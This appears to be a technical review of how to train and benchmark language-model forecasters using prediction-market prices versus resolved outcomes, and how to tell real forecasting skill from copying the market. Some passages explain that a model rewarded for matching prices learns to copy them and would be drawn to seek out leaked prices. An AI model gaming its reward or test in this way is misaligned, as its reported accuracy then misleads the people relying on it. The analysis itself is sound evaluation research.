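The gap is linear in t, so replacing a random outcome with its true probability leaves the average gap unchanged. In the fair coin example, the 80% rollout does worse than the 50% rollout by 0.09 on average, whether the target is the outcome or a price of 50%. However, the 80% rollout still scores better half the time when the target is the outcome, and it never does when the target is the price.

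Even when prices are calibrated, the two targets agree only if the model's evidence doesn't help predict the market's errors. In the earlier example, a market's prices are calibrated, with half its questions at 70% and half at 30%, but traders have missed a piece of evidence worth ten points either way. A researcher who finds the evidence but can't see the price should report 60% when it is favourable. Favourable evidence is equally common at both prices, though, so the average price is 50% whatever the evidence, and a model trained on the price with the same information learns to report 50% every time. Training on prices therefore teaches a model to use only the evidence that traders have already used.

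If the model can see the price, it earns the most reward by copying it, and no other evidence can improve that reward. In the same example, a forecaster who sees a price of 70% and correctly reports 80% gets 0.01 less reward than one who copies the price, although the 80% report is 0.01 better on the Brier score. An old price is less of a problem because a model that sees last week's price and this week's news has to learn how traders respond to news.

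### Random errors and biases

A model trained on prices can sometimes beat them. Suppose the price in the earlier example is still 80% or 60% after the article, but the difference is only noise from a thin market and the true probability is always 70%. The market's average Brier score is then 0.22. The model learns to report the average price, 70%, and scores 0.21. When the difference came from polls, the market scored 0.20 and the model 0.21.

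Averaging doesn't remove an error that all similar prices share. Suppose a market prices long shots at 5% when they happen 4% of the time. A model trained on these prices learns to forecast 5%. The error adds only 0.0001 per question to the model's expected Brier score, but anyone who buys at 5 cents loses 20 cents per dollar on average, and the model's forecast doesn't help them detect the overpricing because it matches the price.

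Whether real markets show this bias depends on how the results are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades. When they pooled all the money, purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, although the confidence interval included zero. The loss was 6.3 cents when they weighted every contract equally. When they grouped related contracts by event and weighted events equally, long shots gained 4.1 cents. Long shots were consistently overpriced in crypto and politics but made money in sports.

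A developer could correct the prices before training, but one correction for the whole market would make the prices in some categories worse. A single calibration curve can hide differences across categories and time horizons, according to *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026).

A slightly biased price can still be a better label than the outcome. Suppose the true probability of a type of long shot is 4% and the price is off by one point. If a model has to learn the 4% from N similar resolved questions, the variance of its estimate is 0.04 × 0.96/N. That exceeds the squared bias of the price, 0.0001, until N reaches 384. With fewer questions, the price is closer on average. If the price is off by five points, it is closer only up to about 15 questions.

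### An experiment with known probabilities

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis by Amit Arnold Levy that appeared online in June 2026, tests both kinds of target. Since nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, the first experiment uses arithmetic word problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treats each answer as a probability. One version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, got a reward for being close to the true answer. A second got a reward for being close to either 100 or 0, drawn at random so that an answer of 60 became 100 with a 60% chance. A third got a reward only for correct formatting.

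After 512 examples, the model trained on true answers got about 75% of the problems exactly right, and the one trained only on formatting got about 67.5%. Models trained on random outcomes averaged about 65% over several runs, so the noisy reward was, if anything, slightly worse than a reward with no information about the answer. Levy concludes that knowing the true probabilities allows "orders of magnitude faster training". The variance calculation also predicts faster training, but the size of the speedup is a guess. Outcome training hadn't yet beaten the formatting reward at 512 examples, so the comparison can't show how many more examples it would need.

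The comparison also put training on outcomes at a disadvantage, as Levy acknowledged in a note added in October 2026. The training method, GRPO, divided each group's centred rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose the true probability is 70% and a group has two rollouts, which report 70% and 90%. After the division, the better one gets +1 and the other −1, however close their original rewards were. With outcomes as the target, the 90% rollout gets the +1 whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so training pushes the model to exaggerate, as would a reward of one point for beating a rival. With the true probability as the target, the 70% rollout always gets the +1, so the division doesn't cause this exaggeration.

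### Polymarket prices as labels

The second experiment used the 512 binary Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume. Perplexity's search-based language model wrote a short news summary for each question, and the reward was the log version of closeness to the current price. The table shows the average reward, where higher is better. The last row was calculated directly, since an answer of 50% earns the same reward whatever the price.

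| Forecaster | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |
| Always answering 50% | −0.69 | |

After training, all three small models were closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. But the score measures agreement with market prices, so it doesn't show that the small models predict outcomes better. Before training, all three were further from the market than a forecaster who always said 50%, and Claude was only a little closer.

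Some of the improvement may not come from reading the news. If the prices averaged 15%, always answering 15% would score −0.42, about the same as two of the trained models. Learning to answer near the average price would also explain why the 7B model did no better than the 1.5B one. Levy's explanation is that the short summaries limited what any model could know. With longer summaries, Claude improved considerably more than the small models did.

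Of 1,024 summaries, eight leaked the market price, one exactly and seven approximately. Four of the eight were in the set used for the table, too few to explain the lead over Claude. But when a model is rewarded for closeness to the market price, a leaked price is more useful than any other evidence, so a model that does its own searching would have a strong incentive to look for one.

Levy's attempt to train on outcomes failed because the models consistently settled on answering 50% to every question. The questions came from Manifold and Metaculus, and the models could read old versions of Wikipedia articles. Levy blames noise at this small scale. Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Turtel, Franklin and colleagues made outcome training work with a 14-billion-parameter model, the largest size Levy tried. The questions and evidence also differed from those in the Polymarket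 run, so noisy outcomes may not be the only cause.

### Mixing prices with outcomes

Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025 to train on both market prices and outcomes, because training only on the market's forecasts makes it difficult to beat the market. As in the earlier examples, the model can average away random errors, but it learns the errors that the forecasts share and gets no reward for using evidence that traders missed.

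Their simulation compares three labels for a question that depends on an intermediate step, such as a rocket flight that depends on an earlier test. The price on the question date had the lowest variance and the highest bias, the outcome had the highest variance and the lowest bias, and the price after the test fell in between. With a moderate number of similar events, the price after the test was sometimes the best label. Xu and colleagues also describe the choice between prices and outcomes as a tradeoff between variance and bias. They add that prices provide many targets before the question resolves, while the single outcome doesn't show which search or reasoning step helped.

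One way to combine the two is to add the rewards, giving weight λ to closeness to the price and 1 − λ to the Brier score. Apart from an amount that doesn't depend on the report, this equals the negative squared distance from a blended label, λb + (1 − λ)y. If the model's honest forecast is q, its best report is

(1 − λ)q + λb̄,

with b in place of b̄ if the model can see the price.

Lee and colleagues also suggest keeping the outcome reward and adding a penalty for distance from the price, measured by relative entropy, with a smaller penalty when few people trade. If the outcome reward is the log score and the distance is the relative entropy of the price with respect to the report, the best report is again a weighted average, and a penalty of weight k is equivalent to a blend with λ = k/(1 + k). The penalty depends on the report, so it doesn't cancel when the trainer centres rewards within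 a group, as a subtracted crowd score does. Reducing the penalty when few people trade is safe because trading volume is known before the outcome.

The next table applies these targets to the market with missed evidence. It covers the case where the price is 70% and the evidence is favourable, so the true probability is 80%, and it assumes unlimited training data. The Brier scores are averages over all questions in that market.

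| Training target | Report, price hidden | Brier score | Report, price visible | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 60% | 0.240 | 80% | 0.200 |
| Blend, 30% price | 57% | 0.241 | 77% | 0.201 |
| Blend, 50% price | 55% | 0.243 | 75% | 0.203 |
| Price | 50% | 0.250 | 70% | 0.210 |

The blends do little harm here, and giving the price a 30% weight roughly halves the variance that comes from the outcome. But no amount of data removes the distortion, so a developer with plenty of similar questions should reduce the price's weight over time.

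Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on announced company takeovers, using labels that blended the outcome with the market's probability, which they inferred from the target company's share price. At announcement, the label for failure gave a 30% weight to the market's probability a week later, and this weight fell to zero as the deal neared its end. They trained the model on 1,244 deals and tested it on 404 later ones. Removing the market's share from the label worsened their main measure, a Brier score that gives failed and successful deals equal total weight, from 0.151 to 0.181.

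The score worsened entirely because of calibration. Its miscalibration component roughly doubled, from 0.039 to 0.081, while the model became slightly better at separating deals that succeeded from deals that failed. In supervised fine-tuning, which was used here, the model learns to reproduce the labels it sees, so training on bare outcomes teaches it to forecast 0% or 100%. A proper score used as the reward in reinforcement learning would penalise such forecasts, so the blend may help less there.

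The fine-tuned model also beat the market's probability, which scored 0.199 after statistical recalibration. The model's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.36 with the market's, so it didn't just copy the market, even though the market price was part of its training label. But weighting failed deals more heavily rewards forecasters for reporting probabilities that differ from what they believe, and the ranking could change under the ordinary Brier score.

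The last suggestion from Lee and colleagues is to give the model the price and information about the market's reliability as inputs, and train on outcomes. In the table, this is the top row with the price visible, and it has the best result. That result is also the hardest to reach, because copying the price already gets the model most of the reward, and it must learn the last 0.01 from noisy outcomes. In the tests by Afifi and colleagues, no model given the price reliably beat it.

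## Telling skill from copying

A model that is given the market price and scores about as well as the price may have learned to weigh evidence, or it may only be repeating the price. To tell these apart, we need a definition of skill that excludes copying. A forecaster has skill relative to a reference forecast if its forecasts contain information about the outcome that the reference lacks and that the forecaster could have had on the forecast date.

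Write r(b) for how often events happen when the reference forecast is b, and r(b, p) for how often they happen when the reference is b and the forecaster reports p. For the Brier score, the amount of skill is

skill = average of [r(b, p) − r(b)]².

One way to tell skill from copying is to measure how much a user's Brier score would improve if they made the best use of both the AI forecast and the reference, instead of the best use of the reference alone. The skill score only compares the two forecasters' errors.

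In the earlier example of a market that missed a piece of evidence, the copier and the noisy copier both have zero skill. The researcher, who can't see the price, and the combiner, who can, both have a skill of 0.01. Yet the researcher has a worse Brier score than the noisy copier.

### Why a good score doesn't settle it

A forecaster that knows very little can still get a raw score that looks respectable. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without news or search. On the later half of the questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes scored about 0.216, so the Claude models beat it by only 0.024 to 0.033. One of the two Qwen models did worse than the constant.

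Even that advantage may come partly from remembered outcomes. Li and colleagues treat questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as unseen, but they list training data running to July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 for three of the four Claude models.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. On the main set of 208 questions, the average forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of the ten large commercial models. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, and whose answers the models therefore could not have learned in training, the gap was 8.9%. The average forecast of all 15 models scored 0.313 on those questions, which is worse than always answering 50%.

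A small positive score relative to the market doesn't prove skill either. In the earlier thin market, where events priced at 70% happen 60% of the time, a model that always corrects 70% to 60% beats the price. It has zero skill by the definition above, because the correction uses no information about any particular event and could come from a lookup table.

A model can also beat the price by luck. The noisy copier loses 0.01 per question on average, but over 100 questions it has about a one in seven chance of finishing ahead of the price. If ten such models enter a benchmark, the chance that at least one finishes ahead is about 77%.

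### Showing and hiding the price

One test is to run the same model with and without the market price, as Afifi and colleagues did. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) did this in *AIA Forecaster* with a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several agents research a question separately. They used the 76 questions that their version of ForecastBench took from prediction markets, and blocked the largest market sites so that the agents couldn't look up the price.

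| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with the price | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search | 0.085 |
| Model with search and the price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model did worse than the market price it was given, so its changes to the price were, on balance, noise. With search, the model beat the price even when it wasn't given the price, which copying can't explain.

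The lead is less certain than it looks in the table. If the forecasts typically differed from the price by 15 points on events with probabilities near 10% or 90%, the standard error of the lead over 76 questions would be about 0.01, so the final lead of 0.021 would be about two standard errors. Superforecasters also beat the price on these questions, scoring 0.074. This suggests the price was fairly easy to beat, perhaps because it was old by the time people and models made their forecasts.

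The difference between the two runs measures how much the price helps the model, but not how much the model's own information would improve a forecast based on the price. A model may gain nothing from the price because its research has already found everything traders know, because it found the odds in a news article, or because it never learned to use a price. Measuring skill requires comparing the run that includes the price with the price itself.

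### Changing the displayed price

Another test is to change only the price that the model sees. If the true price is 70% and the researcher displays 50%, a model that copies the price lowers its forecast from 70% to 50%, while a model that ignores the price keeps its forecast the same.

But a model that combines the price well with its own evidence also changes its forecast a lot when the displayed price changes. Suppose the model has found an article that traders missed, and the article multiplies the odds of the event by 1.71. The model should report 80% if the displayed price is 70%, and 63% if it is 50%. In log odds, its forecast moves exactly as far as the copier's. We would therefore expect a strong response to the price from both a copier and an ideal forecaster.

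Changing the evidence instead of the price distinguishes the combiner from the copier. If the price stays at 70% and the researcher removes the article, the combiner's forecast falls from 80% to 70%, while the copier's stays at 70%. The test needs both the price edit and the evidence edit, and both must be believable. If a model reads that a candidate has withdrawn but sees a 90% price on that candidate, it should distrust the price, and the test would then make it look more independent than it normally is.

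These edits show what changes a forecast, but not whether the change improves it. A model that reacts strongly to irrelevant articles would look independent of the price but have no skill.

### Regressing outcomes on both forecasts

A regression can test for skill directly, by asking which mixture of the price and the model's forecast would have predicted the outcomes best. Alur and colleagues used the mixture wp + (1 − w)b, with w between 0 and 1, and chose the w that minimised the Brier score. With a little algebra, the best weight on the model is

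w = 1/2 + (price's Brier score − model's Brier score) / (2D),

where D is the average squared distance between the two forecasts. If the two forecasters are equally accurate, each gets half the weight. If the model is less accurate, it still gets some weight as long as its deficit is smaller than D. For the noisy copier, the deficit and D are both 0.01, so the weight is zero, as it should be.

The researchers applied this to 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology, with five forecast dates for each. The system's Brier score was 0.126, clearly worse than the market price's 0.111. Yet the regression gave the system's forecasts a weight of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. The mixture of the two scored 0.106, better than either alone.

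By the formula, these numbers imply that the system's forecasts were typically about 21 points from the price. In a separate live test on 1,750 open markets, with the price hidden, the typical distance was 23 points. The system was therefore not copying the price. The best blend of the two moves the price about a third of the way toward the system's forecast, which improves the score by w²D, or about 0.005 per question.

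The five forecasts on each market share one outcome, so the 1,610 forecasts provide far fewer independent observations. An interval that ignored this would be too narrow.

On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the weights were nearly reversed, at 0.87 for the system and 0.14 for the price. The mixture scored 0.079, worse than the system's own 0.075, and Alur and colleagues conclude that the price adds nothing to their forecasts. This is weak evidence, because the system had already seen the price in the run that scored 0.075. If a forecaster has used the price well, a regression will give the price little additional weight. The interval for the system's weight is also wide, from 0.42 to 1.

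Forcing the weights to add up to one can hide skill. The researcher in the worked example would get a weight of 0.2, and the mixture would improve on the price by only 0.002, a fifth of what the forecasts can add. The best combination is the price plus the researcher's report minus 50%. With a price of 70% and a report of 60%, that gives 80%, which isn't between the two. A regression with separate weights and a constant would find this formula. It would also avoid giving the model credit for correcting a price that is consistently too high.

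A regression can't tell skill from a leaked outcome, because both add information that the price lacks. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results revealed something from after the forecast date. The judge model they used to find such leaks missed 9 of the 25 that people found by hand. On ForecastBench, replacing every heavily flagged forecast with 50% barely changed the score, from 0.1159 to 0.1166. On 64 live markets, where nothing could leak, the system scored 0.100 and the price 0.111, but that is too few questions to show a real difference.

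### Beating which price?

A market's price usually becomes more accurate as the question nears its end, so how well a model scores against the market depends on when the two are compared. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, from just after opening to just before closing. The models could search the web for pages from before the forecast date but couldn't see the market price.

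Just after opening, four models had a positive skill score against the price at that moment: Claude Opus 4.5 (+0.167), Kimi-k2.5 (+0.118), GPT-5.2 (+0.085) and Kimi-k2 (+0.011). Claude's score fell to +0.059 a quarter of the way through, −0.136 at the midpoint and −0.829 just before the close, when all ten models scored below −0.7.

The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the early leads are small enough that intervals matter. If the price just after opening had a Brier score of 0.20, Claude's lead would be 0.033 per question. If Claude's forecasts typically differed by 20 percentage points from a price near 50%, the standard error over 150 markets would be about 0.016. A lead of about two standard errors is only modest evidence when it belongs to the best of ten models.

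The late deficits look large partly because the skill score divides by the price's error, which has shrunk by then. If the price had a Brier score of 0.05 just before the close, Claude's skill score of −0.829 would be a loss of 0.041 per question. That is not much larger than the early gain of 0.033, though the skill score makes it look five times as large.

An early lead is also weak evidence that the model knows something traders will miss. Half of these markets had less than $35,000 in total trading, so the first prices may come from a handful of trades. A model can beat such a price by reading public news, and so could any trader.

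*TimeSeek* also covers the 303 cases where Claude's forecast was more than 20 points from the market price. When the price was within 10 points of 50%, Claude won 81% of these disagreements. When the price was above 90% or below 10%, it won only 20%, and its skill score was −0.72.

The second figure is more favourable to Claude than it looks. If winning means being closer to the outcome, Claude could win these cases only when the unlikely outcome happened. That outcome happened 20% of the time, although the market price gave it less than a 10% chance. Claude's disagreement with the price may therefore have been informative, even though its forecasts were much too far from the price. However, there were only 81 such cases, some from the same market on different dates, and pages that got past the date filter could produce the same pattern.

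The final price is the hardest reference to beat, and it is an unfair one for a forecast made months earlier. On Douven's 208 Manifold questions, the final price had a Brier score of 0.098, while the average of the 15 models scored 0.266, or 2.72 times as high. When Douven instead used the price from August 2025, when the latest model's training data ended, the reference scored 0.132 and the ratio fell to 2.01.

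The models lost by a wide margin in both comparisons, but in a closer contest the result could easily depend on which price is the baseline. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.12 would score better than the August price but worse than the final one.

Matching the dates didn't make the comparison entirely fair. About three quarters of the questions had already resolved by August 2025, so their matched price was the closing price, and the models might have seen the answers in training. About a quarter of the markets had no bets before the earliest training cutoffs, so Douven used the probability that the market's creator had set, which defaults to 50%. When he excluded questions like these, the market's advantage over the oldest model fell from 1.80 times to 1.50 times.

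A single forecast should be scored against the market price at the moment the forecast was made. With an earlier price, the model gets credit for news that traders have since read, and with a later price, it is penalised for missing news that nobody had when it made the forecast.

### Relative scores when the price is hidden

*Forecast-Dojo* and *AlphaBet* follow that rule, and both hide the price from the model. All 12 models in *Forecast-Dojo* had a negative Information-α, meaning a lower log score than the market's. The market's favourite outcome was correct 64.5% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the most accurate model.

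The true gap may be larger because the benchmark drops events where the market was nearly certain of the outcome that occurred. This removes some of the market's best forecasts but keeps its confident mistakes, which makes the market look worse than it was. The traders' access to information outside the news archive, mentioned earlier, has the opposite effect.

Relative scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to forecasting. When GPT-5.6 Sol carried a notebook from one forecast date to the next, its Information-α rose from −0.138 to −0.104, and the share of its answers that the benchmark couldn't use fell from 4.5% to 0.5%. The benchmark replaces each unusable answer with equal probabilities for every outcome, which usually scores badly. On the questions where both versions gave a usable answer, the Brier score was 0.001 worse with the notebook.

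The training by Ye and colleagues nearly halved GLM-4.5-Air's log-score deficit against the market. Before training, the deficit was 0.726, almost the same as the 0.727 of a forecaster that gives every outcome equal probability, so the model's research had given it no real advantage over that forecaster.

Besides the evidence swap described earlier, they gave two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the articles found by the trained and untrained versions. Both forecast slightly better from the trained model's articles, with Brier scores 0.011 and 0.012 lower. This is good evidence that the trained model had become better at research, since the other models had no part in its training.

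The larger gain came from reporting. The trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both had the same articles, and by 0.035 when neither had any (0.765 against 0.801, where lower is better). Assigning equal probabilities would have scored 0.771, so much of the gain without articles seems to come from learning not to be overconfident when the model knows little. That makes the model more accurate, but it doesn't help a user who already has the market price. A regression on both the model's and the market's forecasts could test whether the better research would help them.

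### Questions with no market

On questions with no market or visible crowd, a model has no forecast to copy, so good scores are evidence of research and judgement. However, a related market may still exist, and the questions may differ from those that traders care about. Such questions also lack an obvious baseline to compare the model with.

In its bot tournaments, Metaculus compares the bots with each other. In the second quarter of 2025, 54 outside developers and 42 bots run by Metaculus forecast 348 questions, each of which was open for two hours. Metaculus ranked the bots by their Peer scores at the moment each question closed.

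A Peer score depends on who else entered. The same 70% forecast on the outcome that happens earns a bot +34 when the others' geometric mean is 50%, and −13 when it is 80%. On the main site, the Community Prediction averages a Peer score of 12.9 against ordinary users, but a 12.9 in a bot tournament would not be comparable because the opponents are different.

One of Metaculus's own bots, which ran GPT-4o, finished 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. The most likely reason for the decline is that its rivals moved to better models, but Metaculus had also made small changes to the bot, and OpenAI had changed GPT-4o. Ranks also depend on how many bots join late, because each starts with a score of zero, which puts it in the middle of the table.

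For a steadier reference, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer a sample of the same questions, hid their forecasts from the bots, and compared their median with the median of the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones couldn't affect the selection. Over 93 questions, the bots' median averaged −20.0 points against the professionals' (95% interval −28.6 to −11.4), which means it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability.

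The standard set by the professionals can change, however. The bots' deficit was 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 8.9 in the fourth, then roughly doubled as the underlying models improved. Metaculus suggests that the professionals got better at working as a team, and that the multiple-choice and numeric questions added in 2025 were harder for bots. By summer 2026 the deficit had fallen to 0.26 points, though on different questions.

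ForecastBench uses a difficulty adjustment to compare systems that answered different questions in different months. The basic idea is to treat each Brier score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise, estimate all the effects together, and then subtract the question effect from the score.

This corrects a weakness of the Peer score. Suppose model M scores 0.14 on a question where a strong field averages 0.10, and model N scores 0.20 on a question where a weak field averages 0.22. N did better relative to its field. But if the weak field usually scores 0.10 worse than the strong one on questions they share, the strong field would have averaged about 0.12 on N's question. N is then 0.08 behind the strong forecasters, while M is only 0.04 behind. The estimate works only if enough forecasters answer overlapping questions.

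In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported scores on this measure of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model. The median member of the public ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier. By July 2026, the institute judged that the best systems had likely matched superforecasters.

The difficulty adjustment makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't distinguish copying from skill. It subtracts the same difficulty estimate from everyone's score on a question, so a system that repeats ForecastBench's frozen price gets full credit for the price's accuracy.
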